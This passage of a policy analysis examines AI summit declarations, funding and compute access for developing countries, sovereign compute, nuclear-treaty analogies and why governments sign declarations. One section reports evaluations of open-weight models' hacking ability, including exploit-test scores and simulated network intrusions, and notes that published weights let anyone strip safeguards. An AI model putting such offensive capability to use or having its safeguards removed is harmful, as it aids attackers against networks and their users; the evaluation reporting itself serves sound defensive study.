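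The African governments' declaration announces a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, drawn from public, private and philanthropic money, but names no specific contributors. Its promises are ones these governments made to their own citizens, whereas the summit texts mostly concern what the world might do for developing countries. Richer countries did not sign the declaration, so it does not oblige them to contribute to the fund.

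The table sets out what each text contains. Its last column gives the nearest thing to a testbed.

| Text | Compute | Datasets | Testbed or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Not named | Not named | Tools for safety testing, with no offer to share them |
| Seoul leaders' texts, 2024 | Not named | Possible exchange or joint creation, for safety science | Possible "shared technical resources" |
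| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Not named; "AI-related resources" for small firms, universities and others | Evaluation datasets, "as appropriate" | Joint guidelines for safety testing |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Named once, in a list of project areas | "Data" projects, in the same list | "Audit" projects, in the same list |
| Paris Charter, 2025 (ten countries) | "Structured access" | "Structured access" | Independent auditing tools |
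| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Not named; "AI resources" and "AI research infrastructure" | Not named | Tools and benchmarks in the Trusted AI Commons |
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, 2026 (25 countries and organisations) | Wider access | Wider access | None in India's public summary |
| UN resolutions 78/265 and 78/311, 2024 | General help with technology and infrastructure | Data recognised as fundamental | Compatible technical tools and standards |
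| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Partnerships to increase access | Partnerships to increase access to open training data | Common AI standards |
| G20 digital ministers' declaration, 2024 | Better opportunities to use it | Access to training data within a secure legal framework | A toolkit for assessing possible uses of AI |
| Africa Declaration, 2025 | "We shall" deploy it in all regions of Africa | "We shall" set up a framework for open datasets | An innovation sandbox and a regulatory sandbox |

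## How much access to compute and data has followed?

Little public money for compute or data has reached developing countries since the summits began. The best-funded project launched at a summit had more than $400 million in commitments by July 2026, but its first grants totalled only $3.2 million. A global AI fund at the UN was still a proposal. Companies have announced much larger sums for data centres, mostly in a few places such as India and the Gulf states, and they expect to earn that money back.

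### How wide is the gap?

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first attempt to map where cloud companies rent out advanced AI chips. A later Oxford study used the customer websites of nine leading cloud companies and found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries, according to The Decoder. American companies ran 87 of these centres, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart of Oxford data, lists 33 countries, of which 24 have chips suited to training advanced models. The other nine can mostly only run models trained by others.

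The Decoder adds that more than 150 countries have virtually no access to the compute needed for training. That overstates the study, which mapped where chips are, not who can use them. A student in Lusaka can rent a chip in Frankfurt over the internet if she can afford it.

The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes other limits of the method. The method records whether a type of chip is present in a location but not how many there are, so a site with 500 chips counts the same as one with 50,000. It also leaves out government supercomputers and companies' private clusters, and a country whose only AI chips are at a university would score zero.

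The research group Epoch AI estimates each country's computing power by listing large clusters of chips and adding up their performance. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the total and China 15 per cent. Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares, although they have long had strong scientific supercomputers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that two countries hold roughly 90 per cent of the compute behind the leading AI systems, as reported in The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). The two estimates agree, though the panel may have relied on figures like Epoch's.

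Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's count of chip purchases. Some of those chips are in data centres outside the United States.

Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors in late 2024, according to the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives Nvidia a lower share, just over 60 per cent of all AI compute, because it also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

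AI use is spread more widely than AI chips. According to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, nearly 70 per cent of AI's 1.2 billion users live in developing countries. But UNDP also estimates that close to 5 per cent of people use AI in many low-income countries, compared with two in three in some rich ones. Most users in developing countries probably live in the large middle-income ones.

The gap in data is harder to measure. India generates nearly 20 per cent of the world's data but has about 3 per cent of its data-centre capacity, according to Singh and colleagues. Most of that data isn't text that a developer could train a model on, so the 20 per cent figure is little help in judging which languages a model can learn.

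### Grants and public funds

Current AI, a non-profit foundation launched at the Paris summit, has the most money. The French government started it with €100 million, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and Salesforce joined. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that the foundation would support open-source AI to keep a few firms from controlling the technology.

The foundation took 16 months to make its first grants. In June 2026 it gave $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. That is less than 1 per cent of the commitments, though the foundation has also spent money on its own projects, including Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection, and Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations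 built in seven weeks.

The grants mainly pay for data and tools, including datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous people's data inside their territory, and tools for auditing AI systems. Ayah Bdeir, the foundation's chief executive, was asked whether $3.2 million could make much difference and replied that scale "is not always the measure". She has a point about language data, since a small team can do a lot for a language that has almost no recordings. Her answer is less convincing for a foundation that hopes to raise $2.5 billion and build an open alternative to commercial AI, from chips to apps.

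The New Delhi projects seem to have much less funding. Singh and colleagues mention no budget for the charter on spreading AI, and they warn that the Global AI Impact Commons could become an unreliable archive without stable funding.

The UN has so far produced plans for a fund. In July 2025 the Secretary-General delivered *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), which sets out the financing options that members had requested in the Global Digital Compact. The UN progress page *Objective 5.9* marks this milestone as completed because the task was only to submit the report.

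In February 2026, António Guterres told the New Delhi summit that the target for a global fund was $3 billion, which he called less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. He could report more progress on training, as more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity building.

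Other public offers differ in who pays and what a country receives:

- The Africa AI Fund announced in Kigali had no named contributors, so its $60 billion is a target.
- The AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which the G7 backed, opened in Rome in June 2025. Italy and the UN Development Programme use it mainly to connect African firms with investors, partners and providers of compute. A start-up may get a useful introduction there, but it still has to make a deal.
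- China promised in 2024 to hold ten training courses and seminars on AI, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Such courses are gifts and outsiders can count them, but they don't provide any chips.

### Sales, loans and private investment

The UN's financing report distinguishes *funding*, such as grants, which recipients don't have to repay, from *financing*, which also includes loans, guarantees and investments. Most of the large sums announced around the summits are financing in this sense, and some are sales.

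The New Delhi summit produced announcements of more than $200 billion in AI investment, according to Singh and colleagues. Two Indian companies account for nearly all of it. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Enterprises committed $100 billion by 2035. So the largest sums associated with a summit about sharing AI are Indian companies' plans to invest in India. Foreign companies are also building there, including Google, which announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam.

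These projects bring India construction work and data centres that are subject to Indian law. In return, India has given a long tax holiday to cloud companies that use Indian data centres. A university in Assam gets no free computing time unless the government negotiates or pays for it.

India's government is also expanding its public programme, with a target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. Reliance alone plans a one-gigawatt site in Gujarat, which Epoch AI estimated might hold about 450,000 chips, based on its power capacity. Epoch's 2025 list of planned clusters also included sites of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. If companies build even half of these, the United States will have a smaller share of the world's compute by 2030, but the new capacity will be in countries that are rich or very large.

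The United States prefers to sell its AI technology. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export American AI, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, models and software. US government lenders can help finance the purchases. A country that borrows this way can get good equipment sooner than it could otherwise afford it, but it has to repay the loan even if the equipment goes out of date first.

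### What would a pledge buy?

If the entire $3.2 million of Current AI's first grants went to renting H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit of AI compute, it would buy 1.28 million chip-hours at $2.50 an hour. That is enough to keep 146 chips running for a year. The $2.50 price is a plausible round figure, but prices vary with the provider and the contract, and at $5 the money would buy half as many hours.

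Training a national language model with 30 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens (fragments of text, usually shorter than a word) would take about 625,000 chip-hours on H100s. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so this model would need 6 × 30 billion × 5 trillion operations, or 9 × 10^23. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that, or 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour.

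The table uses 10^26 operations as the training compute for a frontier model, which is the level at which California's law on frontier developers starts to apply. The largest training runs today are probably well above that level.

| Job | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour | How many $3.2 million would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group using eight chips for three months | 17,500 | $44,000 | 73 |
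| National language model, final training run | 625,000 | $1.6 million | 2 |
| Frontier training run of 10^26 operations | 69 million | $174 million | About one-fiftieth of one |

The costs include only computing for the final run. A team also has to pay its engineers and usually uses a lot of compute on experiments and failed attempts. Most languages have far less than 5 trillion tokens of text, so the national model would have to learn mostly from English and a few other large languages.

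Modest sums could still help researchers a great deal. Making up Africa's shortfall would cost about $6 million a year at this price, based on Shikoh Gitau's estimate of what the continent needs. Even if her estimate is too low by a factor of ten, Current AI's commitments would cover the shortfall for more than six years.

None of these funds is large enough to compete with the leading companies. The UN's $3 billion would buy 1.2 billion chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company has compute equal to about 1.7 million H100s, which would supply that many chip-hours in 29 days.

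### Should a country own its compute?

People who want more compute in developing countries disagree about whether each country needs its own, and they usually argue in terms of *sovereignty*. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes sovereign AI as a country's ability to govern important AI systems under its own laws, with enough control over data, compute and models to operate them independently. Sovereignty in this sense is a matter of degree, and most countries will depend on foreign companies for something.

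The main argument for local compute is that it gives countries more control. Lehdonvirta and colleagues explain that a government can probably impose its rules on AI systems more easily when the chips are on its territory. The UN's scientific panel also thinks countries increasingly need compute within their borders, whether public or private, to keep their autonomy. President Macron told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that every region should develop its own computing power and models, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

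The American restrictions on some new models in 2026 made this argument more persuasive, and some people in India called for faster work on sovereign AI. But local chips would not have given anyone access to the restricted models. They would have let a country keep running an open model it had already downloaded, which is useful protection if that model is good enough for the job.

Hosting a data centre also gives a country less control than it appears to, because a foreign operator can bring the centre under foreign law. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and estimated from public data that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment value. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that, in the Oxford data, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries count as sovereign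 if that requires a country's own companies to run the data centres on its soil. Even most of those countries depend on American chip designs, and a single Taiwanese company makes almost all the leading chips.

Data centres also need a lot of power and water. One of the Carnegie India essays in the collection by Singh and colleagues projects that Indian data centre capacity will grow from 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 gigawatts by 2030, and that data centres' share of the country's electricity use will rise from under 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. Most are in cities already short of water, and Indian law doesn't explicitly require an environmental assessment before construction.

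The essay's water figures don't appear to match. It estimates that each megawatt uses 25.5 million litres a year, which would come to about 38 billion litres in 2025, but it gives that year's total as 150 billion. The larger figure may include water used to generate the electricity. Either way, a city that offers cheap land to a data centre should find out where the water will come from.

A fixed stock of chips also shrinks quickly as a share of global compute. Stanford HAI reports that global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. India's 100,000 chips would be about 0.6 per cent of that total if they were all as powerful as an H100. After another year of growth at the same rate, they would be under 0.2 per cent. They would still do the same work for an Indian laboratory, so owning chips makes more sense for serving local users than for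 catching up.

The UN's financing report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with unreliable electricity and almost no AI specialists to those that develop their own foundation models. For the lowest two tiers, it recommends a small amount of local compute supplemented by cloud services, paid for by taxes, charity or aid because private investors are unlikely to earn enough there. That seems right, since a health ministry could keep patient records on a local machine and rent larger machines abroad for work that doesn't involve those records. At the price used above, eight rented chips running all year would cost about $175,000, and the ministry could end the rental if the chips weren't being used.

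Many of these countries lack a national AI strategy as well as chips. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy, compared with 59 per cent of all UN members. A government without one may have nobody responsible for deciding how to use the chips.

UNCTAD proposes a shared global computing facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory where many countries use equipment that none of them would build alone. Its members would have to agree on who gets time on the machines. That is harder for ministries with different problems than for physicists who want to run the same experiment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, compares national supercomputers with networks of smaller centres and with vouchers for commercial compute. India has tried both networks and vouchers. Vouchers look like the best first step for a government that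 doesn't know how much compute its researchers will use, because it pays little for those that go unspent.

### A different strategy for India

Konark Bhandari argues in another of the Carnegie essays that access is not enough for a country of India's size. He praises a government white paper that would treat compute, datasets and models as public goods, but points out that it deals with sharing them within India. It does not cover how India could secure its position among the countries that control those resources.

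His answer is for India to become hard to replace somewhere in the supply chain. AI systems increasingly use ordinary processors (CPUs) alongside specialised AI chips. Packaging and testing CPUs is easier than making the most advanced AI chips, and India is already building factories for that work. India also exports Apple products on a large scale, which could lead to more work on Apple's chips. If foreign companies came to depend on Indian factories, India could bargain for access to AI.

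The plan is more realistic than trying to match American spending on data centres, but packaging chips would give India bargaining power only if customers couldn't easily go elsewhere. Several other Asian countries already package chips, so India would need a large share of the market or a process that others can't copy quickly. The idea would also do little for a country like Malawi, which has no electronics industry.

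### Who pays for language data, and who owns it?

In an essay in the same collection, Charukeshi Bhatt argues for spending on language data. She argues that a model trained on few languages makes grammatical mistakes in others and can also give fluent answers based on assumptions from the languages it was trained on most. A farmer asking about a local crop may have no way to notice. Better language data therefore makes a model more accurate as well as fairer.

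Bhatt compares this with image generators, which change a picture when asked to copy it exactly. The comparison is weak because they often change familiar pictures too. Her evidence from Africa is better. Researchers there found that digitised language, taken largely from laws and government documents, felt alien to native speakers in everyday use. A chatbot trained on such text might answer a pregnant woman in official language. Tone also carries meaning in many languages, so a voice chatbot needs recorded speech as well as text.

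Once a dataset exists, someone has to decide who may use it. An open collection of Swahili speech helps a start-up in Nairobi that could not have paid for the recordings, but a large American company can use it too. The South Centre (2026) argues that AI companies already capture value by taking data from developing countries and processing it abroad. It wants the UN's scientific panel to estimate how much that data is worth and work out how those countries could keep more of its value.

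Current AI has run into the same problem. Bdeir told reporters that missionaries' Bible translations became training data for some Indigenous languages before the communities had agreed. The foundation wants communities to help build the datasets and keep them locally, but she admits that none of its grantees has fully settled who owns them.

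## Does wider access to AI raise or lower the risk?

Wider access can raise or lower the risk, depending mostly on what is shared. Giving a health ministry recordings of a local language, or supervised use of a chatbot, creates little danger. Publishing a model that can break into company networks is much riskier, because nobody can take it back. The declarations that call for both safety and access give no guidance for when the two conflict.

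### Kinds of access, ranked by risk

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money that AI earns. Sharing money carries the least risk that the technology will be misused. The risk of sharing resources or access depends mostly on what a malicious recipient could do and whether the provider could stop it later. The table ranks five kinds of access from least to most risky, based on our judgment of those two factors.

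| Kind of access | What could a malicious recipient do? | Could the provider stop it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary datasets, such as recorded Swahili speech | Very little | No, because recipients keep their copies |
| Use of a hosted model | Ask for harmful help, which the provider may notice and block | Yes, by closing the account |
| Compute credits | Run a downloaded model to attack others | Yes, though the provider may not know what the chips are doing |
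| Open weights of a highly capable model | Remove the safeguards and use the model in private | No |
| Capacity to train frontier models | Build a more dangerous model, and perhaps publish it | Partly, by refusing to supply more chips |

Exceptions include a collection of working hacking tools, which is a dataset but belongs near the bottom of the table, and the open weights of a small translation model, which belong near the top.

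The amount of compute also matters. A university group with eight H100 chips would need almost a thousand years to complete a frontier training run of 10^26 operations. Most of the help that the summit texts discuss for developing countries falls in the top three rows of the table, so fears about frontier models are a poor reason to refuse it.

### The case that access raises risk

Advanced AI is *dual-use*, meaning the same ability can help or harm. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or help a criminal break in. If more people have such a model, more will probably misuse it.

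Open weights also make misuse harder to control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. A developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because anyone can then remove the safeguards and run a copy on a private computer.

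Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried to reduce this risk when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised to release the full weights by 4 November. It had noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the training data and to security tasks the model practised on. The company removed both from the open version's training but kept the general programming tasks.

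Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without those cuts. In each test, the model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose, which in a real attack can give an intruder control of the machine. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores, including those of two other open models.

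| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, before the removal of cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the rest of the new training had raised the score by 57 points, six times as much as the removal lowered it. Much of the skill needed to attack software is probably ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

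Britain's AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Kimi as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. According to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Kimi broke all the way into a small network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two of ten. A difference of one success in ten means little. The networks had no human defenders, so the results don't show that either model could defeat a well-protected company. Still, Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost only about $42.

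Martin also reports that in June the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. By November anyone could download a model that did about as well on these tests. The restriction may have given defenders useful time to repair their systems, but only about five months.

### What defenders of open models reply

Moonshot replies that open models also help defenders, because more organisations can use them to inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). AISI also lists benefits of open weights, such as keeping data private and having a model that no provider can change or discontinue. Both would matter to a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records abroad.

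The hospital would need a lot of equipment to run the model, though, and a small ministry that can download it for free may still be unable to use it. The new model is based on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, these would fill the memory of about 18 H100 chips. A hospital that rented those chips from a foreign company would lose some of the privacy that made the open model attractive.

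A stronger objection is that one release may change little. Moonshot said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it seems not to have done so. Kimi could not complete AISI's hardest simulated attack, which two OpenAI models had already completed. If Moonshot had kept its weights private, attackers could still have used DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test.

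That is a fair defence of Moonshot but a poor rule for the whole industry. If every developer may publish any model slightly worse than the best closed one, open models will become more dangerous each year, though no single release will be to blame. AISI estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its December results suggest that the gap has since stayed about the same, while open models have become more capable.

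The Seoul promises did not cover this release, because neither Moonshot nor China had joined them and the ministers' list of severe risks left out cyberattacks. Baptista reports that China has since proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. The effect of these controls on open models will depend partly on whether China treats a public download as an export.

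### The case that access lowers risk

Countries with better access can also find failures that foreign developers miss. A midwife in Mombasa might notice that a chatbot had confused two local names for a medicine, an error that a tester in San Francisco might overlook. If the health ministry can run its own tests, it can make a rule about such errors and check whether suppliers follow it, instead of having to rely on the suppliers' assurances.

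This argument assumes that some failures depend on language or local conditions, that local people are better at spotting them, and that somebody will act on what they find. The first two assumptions are plausible. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) lists reliance on English-centred data as one of the barriers facing countries outside the small group that leads AI development. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that harms in developing countries are under-documented. Before the New Delhi summit, it proposed that those countries lead a review of both harms and successful uses, somewhat like the International AI Safety Report but centred on local concerns.

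The poor documentation is a good reason to pay for local testing, but it also means nobody knows how many extra failures local testers would catch. A few paired trials would help. For example, researchers could give the same medical chatbot to a local team and a foreign one, then compare the dangerous answers each team found.

The weakest assumption is that somebody will act. A small country can refuse to buy an unsafe chatbot, but it may not be able to make a foreign company repair it. Several countries would have more influence if they bought together and demanded the same tests. A government could also use its new skills against its own citizens, since an official who learns to test facial recognition for errors also learns how to use it on a crowd.

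Local testing could help reduce severe risks because safeguards can fail in particular languages. Testers who speak Hausa, for example, could find such a gap before a terrorist does. Local testing otherwise looks less relevant to these risks, since instructions for making nerve gas work the same way everywhere.

Most of this work needs only the safer kinds of access: a hosted model, a set of test questions and perhaps a few rented chips. AISI points out that some safety research requires a model's weights, but a developer could let approved researchers study those on its own machines without publishing them.

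### Trading access for restraint

Governments could also use access as a bargaining tool. Dennis and colleagues suggest giving a country AI benefits, such as chips or models, only if it follows safety rules. That could work if the country wants the help enough to accept limits, the provider is willing to withhold it, and somebody can check that both keep their word. None of the summit texts contains such an offer.

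The best-known precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy. The article also requires members to cooperate in developing this energy if they are able to, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers promised separately to negotiate on disarmament.

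The IAEA provides technical assistance as well as inspections. For example, it helps countries train staff for cancer radiotherapy and control crop pests by releasing sterile insects. This assistance relies heavily on voluntary contributions, and countries outside the NPT can receive it. The word "bargain" therefore overstates the link between aid and restraint.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes tying access to AI more closely to safety regulation. An international agency would promote access to AI and check safety rules, and only countries with certified regulation could import advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a similar idea, in which certified countries would also restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*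 (2025) would go further by denying non-members any chips that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

Chips suit this kind of control in one respect. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with has between six and 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore cut off a country's supply of new chips if it broke the rules.

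### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI models are much harder to control than chips or uranium. An inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, which is usually below 5 per cent in power-station fuel and about 90 per cent in weapons. No similar measurement separates a model that repairs software from one that attacks it. Unlike uranium, models can also be copied, so a country refused chips for training could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it on older or smuggled hardware.

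The politics of AI also differ from those of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses Boudreaux's argument that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in limiting the spread of weapons. He thinks a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI stable. The United States and China do not seem close to such an understanding.

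Governments would also be trading things they mostly don't own. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* lists private control of frontier AI among the obstacles to sharing it. A government can block a company's exports quite easily, but it may have to buy or subsidise access to a model before giving the model away.

Most developing countries can offer little restraint in exchange for help with AI. Malawi could promise not to train a dangerous frontier model, but it has no means of training one. Its promise might become more valuable as costs fall, and a country with large data centres could already help by refusing to host developers who are avoiding rules elsewhere. For now, though, the restraint that matters most would have to come from the United States and China, which don't need aid to build AI.

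The nuclear record also gives poorer countries reasons for caution. India never joined the NPT, which it considers discriminatory because it lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. India, which hosted the New Delhi summit, would probably object to an AI agreement that gave a few countries similar privileges. Countries that provide technology have reasons for caution too, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

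Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use shared AI to pressure weaker ones. This problem is hard to remove because a provider can enforce a bargain only if it can later withhold what it shared. If a country broke its promises, the provider could suspend a hosted model or compute credits, but it could not recall open weights. Yet a ministry that runs its clinics on a foreign model wants assurance that nobody will switch the model off during a trade dispute.

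## Why do some governments refuse to sign, and where else do they turn?

Most governments that don't sign a summit declaration never explain why, but the United States and Britain gave some reasons for declining the Paris statement. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, after its drafters had left out human rights, the United Nations and several other divisive subjects. The weaker text probably helped persuade the United States, but it explains less than it seems to about why so many governments endorsed the declaration. Governments also take their disagreements about AI to the UN, APEC and smaller groups.

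### What endorsing can cost

No court will punish a government for ignoring a declaration it signed, but critics can quote the text. If a minister endorses a sentence against market concentration in AI and then lets the country's largest AI company buy its main rival, the opposition can quote that sentence against her in parliament. Refusing to sign, by comparison, brings an awkward week of press coverage and perhaps annoys the host.

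China endorsed the Bletchley declaration but neither of the Seoul texts. Its absence from the Seoul leaders' declaration was hardly a refusal, since that text came from a small group that had also met without China at Bletchley. Beijing would have been unlikely to accept the leaders' language about protecting "democratic values" anyway. China's decision not to endorse the ministers' statement is harder to explain, because Chinese officials took part in the discussions and Beijing does not seem to have given a public reason. One guess is that China may have seen little benefit in the statement because the ministers assigned much of the work to AI safety institutes, which at that time belonged mostly to the United States and its partners. China later endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts.

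The American government published no list of objections to the Paris statement. The closest it came to an explanation was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February 2025. He said that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and that American AI would stay free of "ideological bias". He also warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes, shortly before China was listed among the statement's endorsers.

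Britain's complaint was almost the opposite. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The government added that it agreed with much of the text and had joined other Paris initiatives on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

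By the standards it applied in Paris, Britain should have refused to sign the New Delhi declaration too. The text does not contain the word "governance", and it covers the security of AI systems rather than national security. Either the British government had lowered its standards within a year or the reasons it gave in Paris were incomplete. Reluctance to be the only large Western ally to take a different position from Washington would explain both decisions, although nobody in government has confirmed it.

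### What changed between Paris and New Delhi

The table compares the Paris statement (copy from the Prime Minister of Canada) with the New Delhi declaration (copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade).

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Three mentions | None |
| United Nations | Cites UN resolutions and supports the planned UN dialogue and scientific panel | No mention; refers to "existing international and other initiatives" |
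| Governance of AI | Five uses of "governance" | None |
| Market concentration | A priority is to avoid it | None |
| Gender equality | One of the subjects for "global reflection" | None |
| Environment | AI should be "sustainable for people and the planet" | AI should be energy efficient |

The Paris statement's title promised "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Neither adjective appears anywhere in the New Delhi text.

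The drafters also added phrases that would please particular governments. "Industry-led voluntary measures" suits the United States, and "respecting national sovereignty" suits China and Russia, which often insist on it. The United States has no reason to object to the sovereignty phrase. An American official could therefore endorse the declaration without contradicting Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, who told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

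Critics found the summit's declaration too generic to protect the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

The United States also had a diplomatic reason to endorse the declaration. During the summit, the host, India, joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for secure chip supply chains that aims to counter China's efforts in AI. Fortune (2026) described this as a sign of much warmer relations after friction over India's purchases of Russian oil. Because the declaration required nothing, endorsing it was an easy courtesy to a new partner. Outsiders cannot tell how much that courtesy influenced the decision and how much the wording did.

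### Who is missing from the New Delhi list?

Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye are the most surprising absences. All three could have joined late, as several countries did, but India's Ministry of External Affairs does not list them among the additions.

None of the three seems to have explained its absence. Nigeria, at least, probably did not stay out because it opposed India's programme, since it had endorsed the Trusted AI Commons, the collection of testing tools that the declaration recognises. South Africa works with India in BRICS. Türkiye endorsed the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, but was already missing from the Paris list before the New Delhi summit. A country can also be missing only because an official never got the necessary signature at home.

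Seven countries endorsed the Paris statement but not the New Delhi one: Nigeria, South Africa, Djibouti, Monaco, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. It is unclear whether the loss of human rights from the text put any of them off. Uruguay raised human rights at the UN in July 2026, but so did Australia and the EU, which both endorsed the New Delhi text.

### Does a longer list need a weaker text?

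Declarations appear to attract more countries when they contain less about safety. At Seoul, ten countries endorsed the leaders' declaration and 27 endorsed the ministers' statement, which includes the plan for risk thresholds. Fifty-eight countries endorsed the Paris text, which has one short paragraph on safety, and 90 endorsed the New Delhi text, which has none.

Those totals depend heavily on which countries attended, so a better comparison is the share of attending countries that endorsed. Britain invited only a small group of countries to Bletchley, and all of those present endorsed a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm. Participants from more than 100 countries came to Paris, so fewer than 58 per cent of the countries represented endorsed the statement. New Delhi also drew representatives of more than 100 countries, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, so its share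 could be anything up to 90 per cent. Both shares are rough because some participants did not represent governments. New Delhi's weaker text did better than the Paris statement on this measure as well.

The New Delhi declaration left out human rights, but the summit also had a new host. Of the 90 countries on the New Delhi list, 39 had not endorsed the Paris statement, and 34 of those had not endorsed any earlier summit text. The newcomers include six of India's neighbours: Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal and Sri Lanka. An invitation from India is a much simpler explanation for their signatures than the change in the text. Nothing suggests that Bhutan, for example, had been waiting for a declaration without human rights in it.

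Other texts with more content have won broad agreement. UN resolution 78/265, which the United States led in 2024, calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and no member, not even Russia, Iran or Cuba, asked for a vote on it. The comparison is imperfect because letting a resolution pass is easier than signing a declaration. Still, it suggests that ninety governments could have agreed on a text that included human rights.

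The word "risk" did not always prevent agreement either. APEC is a group of 21 Asia-Pacific economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. In July 2026, five months after the New Delhi summit, its AI forum in Chengdu issued a statement encouraging members to consider "policies that address risks". Guangming Online's *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English.

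The claim is partly right. The omissions probably helped bring in the United States, and perhaps Britain with it, but they do not explain why dozens of smaller countries joined the list. The drafters also seem to have cut more than they needed to.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

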